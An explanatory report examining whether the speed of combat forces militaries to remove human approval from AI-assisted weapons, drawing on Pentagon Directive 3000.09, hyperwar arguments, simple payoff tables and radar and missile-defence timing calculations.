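# How the speed of combat pushes militaries from AI decision support to autonomous action

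## What counts as removing the human approval step?

Armed forces use software to find targets, rank them and propose responses. If a person then takes the action, the software is decision support. In autonomous execution, the system itself fires, jams or strikes within limits that someone set beforehand, and nobody approves the individual action. The two differ in the approval step, the point at which a system stops and waits for a person to say yes before it acts. Many writers on war argue that some kinds of fighting leave no time for this step. Checking that argument against real weapons requires knowing whether the step is still there, which is hard to tell because the same radar, launcher and computer can often run with or without it.

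When an anti-ship missile heads towards a warship, the ship's radar detects it, and the defence software works out its course, classifies it as hostile and calculates when an interceptor must launch.

Suppose the software shows an officer a request to fire and waits. The interceptor launches only if she presses the button, so if she is busy with another screen, the missile arrives unopposed. She is a human in the loop because the system acts only after a person approves.

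With one setting changed, the software announces that it is about to fire, and the officer can press a button to stop it. If she is busy with the other screen, the interceptor now launches anyway. This setting makes her a human on the loop, meaning that the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. The veto window is the time between the announcement and the last moment when her button still works.

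In the final case, the officer has no veto button, or has one but too little time to use it. The software launches the interceptor as soon as the radar track meets its criteria, and the officer learns of the engagement (the use of a weapon against a particular target) from the sound of the launch. The human is then out of the loop, meaning no person can observe and stop the system in time. Because this depends on the time available as well as the controls, the same installation can have a human on the loop against a single slow aircraft and out of the loop against a salvo of fast missiles, with no change in settings.

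Specialists in cockpit automation have names for the two supervision rules involved here. Under management by consent, the system does not act until the operator approves. At the end of its cruise, for example, an Airbus A320 will not begin a programmed descent until the pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the system proceeds unless the operator intervenes, much as an airliner's flight computer flies the rest of a programmed route unless the crew changes it.

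The choice of rule determines what happens when an officer hesitates over an object on the ship's radar. Under management by consent, the ship does not fire, which spares a friendly helicopter but lets a real missile through. Under management by exception, the ship fires, which stops a real missile but shoots down a friendly helicopter.

In this report, the approval step counts as removed when the system acts if the operator does nothing. This includes systems with a human on the loop, who can only veto an action, as well as systems with a human out of the loop. The test does not measure the quality of human control. An alert officer with a long veto window may well have more control over a weapon than a tired one who has two seconds to click "approve" and always clicks it. But an outsider can apply the test, because what a system does without human input follows from its design and settings,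 whereas the care somebody took before pressing a button usually leaves no trace. Experiments are needed to determine how often people with only a veto catch mistakes.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute describes people who trust an automated system until they can no longer question it or no longer care to. A system that waits for such a person's approval still has a human approval step, though that step may have little value.

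### Which links a machine can take over

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the kill chain. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described the same process more generally, as a repeating cycle: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means making sense of what one has observed using what one already knows. The cycle repeats because each action changes the situation, which gives something new to observe. On the warship, detecting the missile is part of observing, and tracking and classifying it are part of orienting. Choosing to engage is the decision, and launching and steering the interceptor are the action.

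Software can do nearly all of this without removing the approval step. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out most precisely how much. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may search for, track and identify potential targets by itself and bring them to the operator's attention. Once the operator has selected targets, it may prioritize them, choose when to fire and guide the munition in. "Fire and forget" missiles that find their target only after launch also qualify, if the crew uses them in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

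For the human approval step to remain, only the selection of the target has to stay with a person. In Boyd's terms that is the decision, and a machine can handle the other phases. A weapon may be highly automated and still have a human in the loop, so counting its automated functions gives little idea of whether the approval step has gone. Gregory Allen makes a similar point in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He notes that when a Pentagon official spoke of using AI to improve the flight of hypersonic missiles, the official was talking about guidance and navigation, which have no bearing on whether a weapon is autonomous under the Pentagon's policy.

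### Approval in advance

A person can also give approval long before the weapon fires. A commander activates a system for a certain area, period and type of target, and the system then engages anything that fits. One clear example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from the early 1990s. As Allen describes it for CSIS, the Harpy in its autonomous mode circles over a region for up to nine hours, searching for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars. When it detects a match, it homes in on the source and attacks. Someone chooses the region, loads the library and decides to launch the drone, but no one approves the specific radar it attacks.

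Setting such limits in advance does not restore the approval step in the sense used here, because after activation the system strikes if no one does anything. It arguably counts as human approval for the purpose of holding someone responsible, since the commander has made a decision and can answer for it. But the commander has approved a description, expecting everything that matches it in that place over those hours to be a proper target. Nine hours is long enough for an air-defence crew to move its radar next to a clinic. An officer who approves a single shot can consider the target itself and what is near it at that moment.

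The directive's glossary draws the boundary in nearly the same place. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group" instead of an individual target. The group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, but not a general class of targets or a type, such as one model of tank. An officer who authorises attacks on any tank of that model therefore leaves target selection to the machine.

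In the field, the difference can become unclear. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on the legal and policy site Just Security, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. Under the test used here, the approval has probably lapsed, because the drones would have to work out for themselves which tanks belonged to the original formation, and no person has approved that selection.

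The same article gives an example of the gap between what a weapon can do and how its owners use it. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", able to fly the whole mission while a person supervises. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly being used as a semi-autonomous one. Marketing material is therefore weak evidence of whether a person has to approve an attack. That depends on the setting in use at the time, which armed forces rarely publish.

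### The definitions in Directive 3000.09

Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which let an operator step in and end engagements. The Pentagon therefore counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can veto its actions, as does the test used here. "Human in the loop" corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and "human on the loop" to its operator-supervised one.

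The definition of the supervised category is looser than the phrase "human on the loop" suggests. The operator has to be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", not necessarily before the first shot. A gun that fires on its first target faster than anyone could react might well satisfy the definition if an operator could switch it off before the third or fourth. The human is still out of the loop for the first target, because there is no time to veto that shot.

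Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the core definition dates from the original 2012 directive. The current version drops one word, changing "human operator" to "operator". This seems to make little difference, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive covers force applied by a weapon system, whether lethal or non-lethal, and whether kinetic (physical impact or explosion) or non-kinetic. It does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, however autonomous, or to mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which Human Rights Watch noted has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

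Another exclusion, for systems that are not weapon systems, may matter more than any of these. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that people still read the definition as if it were about the drone or the missile, while the software that assigns targets to a whole force increasingly does the selecting. They want the directive to cover any such software once it can select and engage targets without an operator. Their reasoning fits the definition, which depends on what a system does and does not mention what it is made of. But the software remains decision support as long as a person approves each of its proposals, even under a wider definition.

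The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires a senior review of them unless an exemption applies. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Allen reported for CSIS that, by 2022, no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the version of the review then in force.

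Semi-autonomous weapons skip the review if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. A weapon with both modes does not get that exemption, even if its crews always use the one with approval. Three uses of autonomous weapons are exempt as well:

| Exempt use | Must an operator be able to intervene? | Permitted targets | Does the exemption depend on time pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
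| Local defence of installations with personnel, or of platforms with people on board | Yes | Materiel | Yes: "time-critical or saturation attacks" |
| Defence of deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | Yes | Materiel | No |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No | Materiel | No |

Materiel means equipment, so none of the three exemptions covers a weapon that selects people as its targets. A saturation attack has more simultaneous threats than the defence can handle one by one. Speed is the reason for lighter scrutiny in the first row, which would cover the warship's defence system that fires at an incoming missile unless the officer stops it. Speed does not explain the other two exemptions. An operator-supervised weapon guarding an uncrewed boat is exempt whether the attack takes seconds or an hour. The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which can include some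 kinds of electronic attack, does not even require that an operator be able to intervene.

Exempt weapons skip only the senior review. Like all the others, they must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and go through testing and legal review. They must also complete an engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break it off or get further input from the operator. A person therefore approves the engagement in advance, and that approval holds only within those limits.

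The directive contains no general requirement for a human in the loop, and the phrase does not occur in it. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Yet senior people have kept saying that a human is required. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. Allen judged that Pelini was simply wrong, and that the policy expressly exempted from review something he believed it ruled out.

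The belief that Directive 3000.09 requires a human "in the loop" has persisted since the directive was revised. In 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the use of autonomous capabilities under the directive has always involved a human operator "in the loop". This misdescribes the directive's text, and as a description of practice it is hard to reconcile with the directive's exemptions for weapons that fire unless somebody stops them.

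## Why would speed push people out of the decision?

The exemption in Directive 3000.09 for "time-critical or saturation attacks" assumes that a defender may not have time to approve each shot. Americans had publicly debated that assumption since the 1980s, at first over a weapon the United States never built.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find out whether the United States could shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles. A missile is easiest to hit just after launch, while its engines burn. It is bright and fairly slow, and it still carries all its warheads. But this boost phase lasts five minutes at most, and interceptor rockets fired from orbit would have needed two minutes or more to arrive. The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit*, an article from early 1988, gives the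 planners' timetable. Satellites would register the attack about 30 seconds after it began, and the interceptors had to leave at about 58 seconds, so the commander had 28 seconds to decide.

Critics concluded that a computer would end up giving the order to fire. Congress responded with a law barring SDI's managers from developing command systems able to open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" (quoted in Lakoff and York, 1989, *A Shield in Space?*). General James Abrahamson, who ran SDI, had no objection and told a senator that a person would make the final decision. He said that making it 40 to 100 seconds after a Soviet launch would hardly reduce the shield's performance. Pentagon officials added that a commander would probably have seen days or weeks of rising tension beforehand.

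Lakoff and York thought the person deciding in those seconds was more likely to be an officer in charge of the shield than the president. The officer would be "preprogrammed" to know what to do in a range of contingencies. According to the Monitor, a study for the SDI organisation concluded that no team of officers could run the battle in detail, and predicted that computers would eventually assign weapons to targets. The law therefore kept a human decision to switch the shield on, but nobody would have approved the individual interceptors. Time pressure had moved approval down the ranks and made one approval cover many shots, which is more common than removing human approval entirely.

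### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

The argument returned in a broader form once machine learning began to work well. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Work (2015) insisted that only humans should decide when to use lethal force. But he wanted a machine to protect Americans who came under attack "at machine speeds". His examples were air defence, cyber defence and the jamming of unfamiliar radar signals. In each case, the speed of an opponent's missile, program or radar determines how quickly the defender must respond.

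John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, head of the AI company SparkCognition, went much further in their 2017 article "On Hyperwar". They defined hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from Boyd's cycle, as quoted in American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, so that the cycle takes almost no time. Elsewhere they describe people giving broad instructions to machines, which then plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of individual decisions with no further input. These machines conduct most of a campaign, rather than defending a ship or a network as Work's machine does.

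Husain was more guarded in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). He said that pulling the trigger might still require a human for the foreseeable future, particularly in low-intensity conflict, and that people would still choose whether to start a war. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) wrote that hyperwar could "eventually" minimise human control over most decisions.

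Some Chinese officers and military academics had made a similar forecast. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), which draws on Chinese-language plans, articles and patents, reports that certain thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, after which the human mind could not keep pace with combat. Commanders would then be "on the loop", with ultimate authority but no part in each decision. By the definitions used here, however, a commander who cannot keep pace is out of the loop, because there is too little time to use a veto.

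Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, introduced the Chinese phrase to a wider American audience. In CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he weighed the competitive advantage of machine speed against the danger of humans ceding control. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he still expected incentives for speed to push humans out of the loop, but over decades.

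The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were in conversation with one another. Work gave his speech at CNAS. Kania was an adjunct fellow there, and Scharre wrote the preface to her study. The transcript of CNAS's *AI Task Force Press Briefing* (2018) lists Work, Husain and Scharre as speakers. Kania also found that the PLA had been following the Pentagon's plans closely.

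Stripped down, the argument they share has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The side that observes, decides and acts faster wins.
2. Waiting for a person's approval costs enough time to change the result.
3. Rivals will stop waiting.
4. So each side has to stop waiting too.

### Does the faster side win?

The usual reason for thinking so comes from Boyd's cycle. A force that completes the cycle faster than its opponent can act while the opponent is still reacting to a situation that no longer exists. Armed forces call the speed of one side's cycle relative to the other's "tempo". Work had a recent case in mind. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that they came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of transmitting by radio. If the gunners had been slower, the Ukrainians might have moved before the shells landed. The example supports the premise, but only at a scale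 of minutes, and nothing in it suggests that the Russian guns fired without an officer's order.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay use economics to challenge the premise in their 2022 article *Prediction and Judgment*. They treat AI as a cheap source of prediction, meaning the use of data to fill in missing information. A decision also needs judgment about which outcomes are worth having and what is worth giving up for them, and a force that predicts quickly but judges badly will reach the wrong target sooner. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheaper, the ingredients that go with it become more valuable, so on their account AI makes people more important in war.

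For some tasks, though, people can make the judgments beforehand. A warship's captain can decide in advance that she wants incoming missiles stopped. The system then has to predict whether an object is a missile and whether it is heading for the ship, and a machine has the advantage there because it is faster. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to do well where the data are good and the judgment is clear. Their objection therefore applies to the hyperwar campaign, where aims shift and the enemy works hard to spoil the data, but not to the missile interceptor.

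Others hold that a better decision beats a faster one. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, notes that Boyd saw orientation as more than a delay between seeing and acting, and doubts that AI can replace people in understanding a strategic situation. Work made a similar point with the story of two amateurs with three personal computers who beat a field of chess masters and machines in 2005. But quality can make up for lateness only while there is still something to decide. Even an excellent decision to launch an interceptor is useless after the missile has hit. Kania also wondered how long the American faith in human intuition would last where fighting runs at machine speed. Chess gives reason for doubt, since programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little.

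Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, examined the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control in "When Speed Kills" (2019). GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk on the same theme, about arms races and the stability of deterrence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. Speed multiplies whatever a machine does, including its errors, which is a good reason not to hand over a campaign to machines. That reason has less force for a crew under attack, who will lose the ship anyway if they wait too long.

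### Does approval cost decisive time?

A person can approve a response in time if the sensors and software, plus the person, need no longer than the time between the start of an attack and the last useful moment to respond. In the SDI timetable, that window was 58 seconds and the sensors and software needed 30, which left 28 seconds for the person.

Faster weapons shrink T, which writers on hyperwar concentrate on, but better software also shrinks M. If the satellites had registered the attack after 10 seconds, the commander would have had 48 seconds. Horowitz (2026) makes this point about nuclear warning in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, where he writes that recognizing a launch sooner could give more time to whoever must respond. Automating observation and orientation can therefore leave enough time for the approval step.

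Where no incoming weapon fixes T, the same improvement has the opposite effect. Suppose two hours pass between sighting a target and hitting it, and an officer's approval takes one minute of that. Dropping the approval step would save less than 1 per cent of the time, so no commander would bother. If software then finds targets faster and launchers stand closer, so that everything except approval takes four minutes, the approval minute becomes a fifth of the total. The officer is now the bottleneck, though she works as fast as before. Decision support therefore creates pressure for autonomous execution, even if nobody intended it to.

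A delay for human review can also prevent mistakes. Lakoff and York point out that ground-based missile defence, with 15 to 30 minutes to respond, left time for people to intervene, and that operators had used that time to identify false alarms. Whether a delay does more harm than good depends on how often the machine is wrong. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* (2026) makes a similar distinction for computer networks, where it considers letting software flag problems and people decide fine for routine work but not for contested conditions.

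### Will rivals stop waiting?

Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they distrust their own people, a reason that has little to do with speed. He cited Soviet plans for a fully automated system to find and strike targets. He also quoted Russia's chief of the general staff, who thought a fully robotic unit able to operate independently might soon be possible.

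Kania's evidence on China is mixed. Chinese commanders tend to distrust subordinates and to bypass them by directing units in the field themselves, so AI might appeal to them as a way to rely less on people. But they may be just as reluctant to delegate to software, and the Communist Party would worry about anything that challenged its authority over the army. Kania found no settled PLA view and thought an imminent move to full autonomy unlikely. The general then in charge of the PLA's science and technology commission expected the highest form of intelligence to be a hybrid of human and machine.

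*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, published by INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, has since recommended moving the human to a supervisory position above the decision cycle. That is close to what the Chinese authors Kania cited had predicted. Each country can now cite the other's literature as proof that the other is about to automate. This literature shows that officers on both sides take the idea seriously, but it is poor evidence of what either side has fielded.

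Militaries may show restraint because, as Horowitz writes, they "want their systems to work". Generals test equipment before they rely on it and like to keep control of their weapons, so they have reason to be wary of software that might fail in battle because its makers trained it on the wrong data. Some of that software is also very hard to test. In its 1988 study *SDI*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected dependable missile-defence software to be a formidable challenge because nobody could test it realistically.

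His argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, his subject, and he says that trust matters much more there than for ordinary weapons. He also accepts that a state afraid of losing its nuclear forces to a first strike might take more risks with automation, and that politicians who expect wars at machine speed may press reluctant officers to adopt AI sooner. Wanting a system that works can also favour automation, because a defence that let missiles through while waiting for a tired lieutenant would fail the navy's own standard.

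### Two payoff tables

If a rival may well stop waiting for human approval, whether others must follow depends on what each side gains and loses. A simple game shows how. States A and B each choose whether to keep the approval step or automate. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| Mistakes are cheap | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
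| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by automating whether B keeps approval (4 against 3) or automates (2 against 1), so automating is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both automate and get 2, when they could have had 3 by both keeping approval. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who says "each side must" is assuming that the two sides are in it.

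Now let automated mistakes be expensive. The machines shoot down friendly aircraft, say, or start a fight that neither government wanted.

| Mistakes are costly | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A automates | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A now prefers to keep it too (4 against 3). If B automates, A still prefers to automate (2 against 1). Mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable, because in either case neither state gains by switching alone. The outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A thinks that B will keep approval with probability p, keeping approval is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to A, or 1 + 3p. Automating is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping approval is therefore better for A only when p is more than one half.

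So gloomy forecasts about rivals can lead to a race to automate even when restraint would suit everybody. Rivals also struggle to reassure each other. Inspectors can count launchers, but they can hardly see from outside whether the software waits for human approval, and a crew can change that setting in a moment. Requiring approval would be the better choice even against an automated opponent only if mistakes were so terrible that mutual automation was worth less than 1 to each side.

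### Imposed speed and chosen speed

B's approval step makes no difference to a warship under missile attack, although both tables assume it matters to A. A missile flies just as fast whether an admiral launched it after a week of deliberation or a computer launched it, so the crew under attack has the same few seconds to respond. The crew would still have reason to automate even if every rival promised to keep a human in the loop.

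A headquarters working through a list of enemy depots may want to strike forty a day because the enemy manages twenty, but it has no fixed deadline and won't be hit because an officer takes another ten minutes over one of them. The force has chosen its tempo and could choose another, though with some disadvantage. Here a rival's behaviour does matter, and the tables apply. A mobile missile launcher that will drive off in ten minutes is an intermediate case. It imposes a deadline on whoever is hunting it, but missing that deadline usually means losing an opportunity, whereas the warship's crew would lose their ship.

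The case for hyperwar depends on an unacknowledged difference between speed that an attacker imposes and speed that commanders choose. Its convincing examples, such as missile defence, involve imposed speed, but its conclusion that machines will run most of a war mostly concerns chosen speed.

Armed forces also have reasons unrelated to speed for dropping human approval. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board listed six operational difficulties that autonomy could ease. One was the need for rapid decisions, and the others included intermittent communications, large volumes of data, dangerous missions and endurance. When jamming cuts the link to a drone, its operator cannot approve anything, however much time there is, so the drone can only act alone or do nothing.

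A shortage of operators can look like a shortage of time. Work anticipated a single mission commander directing a whole swarm. If that commander supervises 20 drones and needs 15 seconds to check each proposed target, a full round takes five minutes, and the last drone in the queue may lose its target while it waits. A few more operators would solve that problem, but they would not have helped the SDI commander who had 28 seconds.

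These motives often occur together, and a manufacturer may well prefer to cite speed. But if the approval step was removed because of jamming, a more robust communications link could restore it, and the case is not evidence that combat has become too fast for human thought.

### What to ask of each mission

Four questions distinguish the missions in which speed forces people out of the decision from those in which it is one reason among several, or an excuse.

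1. Who sets the deadline? An incoming weapon may set it, or a fleeting target, or the force's own wish to move faster than its enemy. If the force chose the pace, one has to ask what slowing down would cost.

2. How easily can a machine recognise the target? A ballistic missile has a track that little else in the sky resembles. A man carrying a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or somebody trying to surrender. The harder the recognition, the more an approval step is worth, provided that the person giving approval can see something the machine has missed.

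3. What does a mistake cost, and can anyone undo it? A wasted interceptor costs money, and an operator can switch off a jammer aimed at the wrong signal. A missile fired at an airliner cannot be called back once it hits. These costs also decide which of the two payoff tables fits.

4. Can the system reach its operator, and is the operator free to answer? If the link is down or one person is watching twenty screens, approval may disappear from a mission that left plenty of time for it.

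## How many seconds do missile attacks leave a defender?

An incoming missile sets its own deadline, so missile defence is the mission where simple arithmetic can best test the argument from speed. On the warship, six steps have to fit between the moment the missile comes into view and the moment it hits: detection, tracking, identification, the decision to engage, launch and the interceptor's flight. Physics and engineering largely fix the length of every step except the decision, which gets only what the others leave:

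time to decide = time from first view to impact − (detection + tracking + identification + launch + interceptor flight)

The time left for a decision can be negative. The ship then cannot stop the missile even if the decision is instant, so removing the need for an officer's approval would not save the ship.

### How far a radar can see

Against a missile that skims the sea, the curve of the Earth determines when the clock starts. Radar waves travel in almost straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot see a missile below its horizon. The lower atmosphere bends the waves downwards a little, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. The greatest distance at which the radar can see a target is then about

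distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 m above the water can see a missile flying at 5 m from about 28 km away. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 92 seconds, and at 850 m/s it needs only 32. These are upper limits, since the radar may take a while to pick out a small missile among reflections from the waves.

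| Radar | Target | Distance at first view | Target's speed | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, 20 m | Missile at 5 m | 28 km | 300 m/s | 92 s |
| Ship, 20 m | Missile at 5 m | 28 km | 850 m/s | 32 s |
| Ship, 40 m | Missile at 5 m | 35 km | 850 m/s | 41 s |
| Aircraft, 9,000 m | Missile at 5 m | 400 km | 850 m/s | 470 s |
| Ship, 20 m | Glide vehicle at 30,000 m | 732 km | 2,400 m/s | 305 s |

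Speed alone is a poor guide to how long a crew has to respond. The glide vehicle in the last row is an unpowered craft accelerated by a rocket. It flies almost three times as fast as the faster sea-skimming missile, but the ship has more than nine times as long to respond because the vehicle flies so much higher.

A higher radar also gives the crew more time. Doubling its height on the ship adds nine seconds, while putting it on an aircraft adds more than seven minutes, enough for the officer to call a superior. However, keeping an aircraft up day and night is expensive, and the ship would also need an interceptor that can use the aircraft's tracking data to hit a missile still below the ship's horizon. If a crew has only half a minute to respond, that is partly because of what its navy chose to buy.

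### When eight missiles arrive together

The 850 m/s missile leaves the defender 32 seconds. Tracking and identification might use 4 of them, and the last useful interceptor might need 6 to launch and reach the missile at a safe distance from the ship. That leaves 22 seconds for decisions. If the officer takes 6 seconds over each approval to look at the track, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft and press the button, she can approve three engagements in 18 seconds. A fourth approval would come 2 seconds too late, so in a raid of eight missiles, five would meet no interceptor.

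If the eight missiles flew at 300 m/s, she would have 82 seconds for decisions and could approve thirteen engagements, more than she needs. Her total time would be a little under three times as long, but she could approve over four times as many engagements because the other steps would still take only 10 seconds. Against the fast missiles, three officers could approve nine engagements if no two worked on the same missile, but a raid of sixty such missiles would need twenty officers.

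The software can instead show the eight tracks as one group, which the officer approves with a single press. If she takes 6 seconds, she finishes with 16 to spare, and a raid of sixty would take her no longer. The ship still does not fire unless she approves. But she spends less than a second on each track, so she is more likely to miss the one that is really a returning helicopter. Even if she used all 22 seconds, she would have less than 3 seconds per track.

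A ninth missile that crosses the horizon ten seconds after the others is not in the group she approved. She can approve it separately, if she has time, or she can approve anything fast and low that comes from the north-east during the next two minutes, which covers the ninth missile and any that follow. With the second option, she approves a description in advance and the software selects the targets. An attacker who staggers a raid therefore pressures the crew to approve rules instead of individual targets.

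In this example, an officer facing one fast missile would have plenty of time for a 6-second approval, but the attack includes too many missiles for the officer to approve each shot.

### What hypersonic weapons change

Hypersonic weapons often appear in arguments that people have become too slow. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, write that a hypersonic attack would be over before human officers could deal with thousands of tracks. "Hypersonic" means faster than Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound), and long-range ballistic missiles have flown faster than that since the 1950s. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, gives a flight time of about 35 minutes for a ballistic missile with a range of 10,000 km. Its average speed is therefore nearly 4,800 m/s, twice that of the glide vehicle in the table.

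Tracy and Wright (2020), in *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated the flight of hypersonic gliders and found that they cross intercontinental distances more slowly than ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories, which are flatter than the usual high arc. Air resistance slows a glider for most of its journey, while a ballistic warhead coasts through space.

Low flight shortens the warning a defender gets from ground-based radar. A long-range ballistic warhead climbs more than 1,000 km, so a radar near its target could detect it roughly ten minutes before impact, compared with about five minutes for the glider.

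Satellites can make up much of the difference in warning time. Tracy and Wright also found that existing sensors can detect gliders, and infrared satellites can spot the hot exhaust of the rocket that launches one. A glider traveling 2,000 km at 2,400 m/s is in flight for nearly 14 minutes, and a country with such satellites would know about the launch for most of that time. A satellite warning is usually too imprecise to guide an interceptor, but it can alert the crew and let a commander consider what she is willing to approve before the ship's radar detects the glider.

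Manoeuvre is harder to deal with. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity determines the warhead's path, and the defence can calculate where it will land. A glider that accelerates sideways at half the strength of gravity is almost 9 km from its original path after a minute. Several ships or cities may remain possible targets until late in the flight, so an officer may have minutes left and still not know whether the weapon is coming towards her. Approving an interception early is less useful if nobody can yet tell which battery should fire.

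Turning also slows a glider. In *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023), Wright and Tracy found that a glider must stay well above Mach 5 throughout its glide to evade the best current interceptors that work inside the atmosphere. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) calls the weapons evolutionary at best, though it accepts that they could have some niche uses. The group campaigns for arms control and employed Tracy at the time of the simulations, so it is hardly neutral, but its main points about flight time and detection follow from the simulations.

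The warship example also shows a flaw in the argument about thousands of tracks, which would overwhelm an officer whatever their speed. The glider gives the ship 305 seconds. If tracking, launch and interceptor flight take a full minute of that, one officer still has time for forty approvals of 6 seconds each.

### Why boost-phase interception leaves least time

A defender can target a long-range ballistic missile in any of three phases. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the boost phase, when the engines burn, at three to five minutes; the midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts through space, at 20 to 30 minutes; and the terminal phase, when the warhead falls through the atmosphere, at less than a minute. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, gives about 30 seconds for the terminal phase.

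The terminal phase is the shortest, but it does not necessarily leave the least time for a decision, because the defence has already had more than 20 minutes to watch the warhead and can have obtained approval long before. In midcourse, the defence usually lacks information rather than time. Light decoys follow the same path as the warhead because there is no air to slow them, and an officer who cannot tell them apart after one minute may still be unable to after ten.

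Boost-phase interception avoids the decoys by hitting the missile before it releases them, but the clock starts at launch and the interceptor has a long way to go. Early-warning satellites cannot reliably detect a solid-fuel missile until about 30 seconds after launch, when it has reached a height of roughly 7 km. The defence needs another 15 seconds of tracking to calculate a firing solution, meaning which interceptor can meet the missile and where. The hit must then come at least 5 seconds before the engines burn out, or the warhead will already have nearly the speed it needs. Wright worked through this budget for a missile that burns for three minutes:

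| Event | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missile | 30 s after launch | 30 s after launch |
| Firing solution ready | 45 s | 45 s |
| Interceptor fires | 45 s | 75 s |
| Last useful moment for a hit | 175 s | 175 s |
| Time left for interceptor flight | 130 s | 100 s |

The 30 seconds in the right-hand column are close to the 28 seconds that the Strategic Defense Initiative's planners allowed in the 1980s. Computers have improved greatly since then, but a missile still takes just as long to climb into view.

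Waiting those 30 seconds would require many more interceptors. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving relative to the ground, so a defence needs enough of them to have one within reach of every possible launch site at all times. An interceptor with less time to fly covers a smaller area. The American Physical Society's study group estimated that stopping ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors with no decision time and about 36,000 with 30 seconds. Because the area covered varies with the square of an interceptor's reach, this 2.25-fold increase implies that waiting cuts that reach by a third. Over the 30 seconds, each second of decision time adds an average of about 670 interceptors.

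Older liquid-fuel missiles burn for longer, which gives the defender more time. Against ten of them, the same 30 seconds would raise the number from about 4,000 to 5,500.

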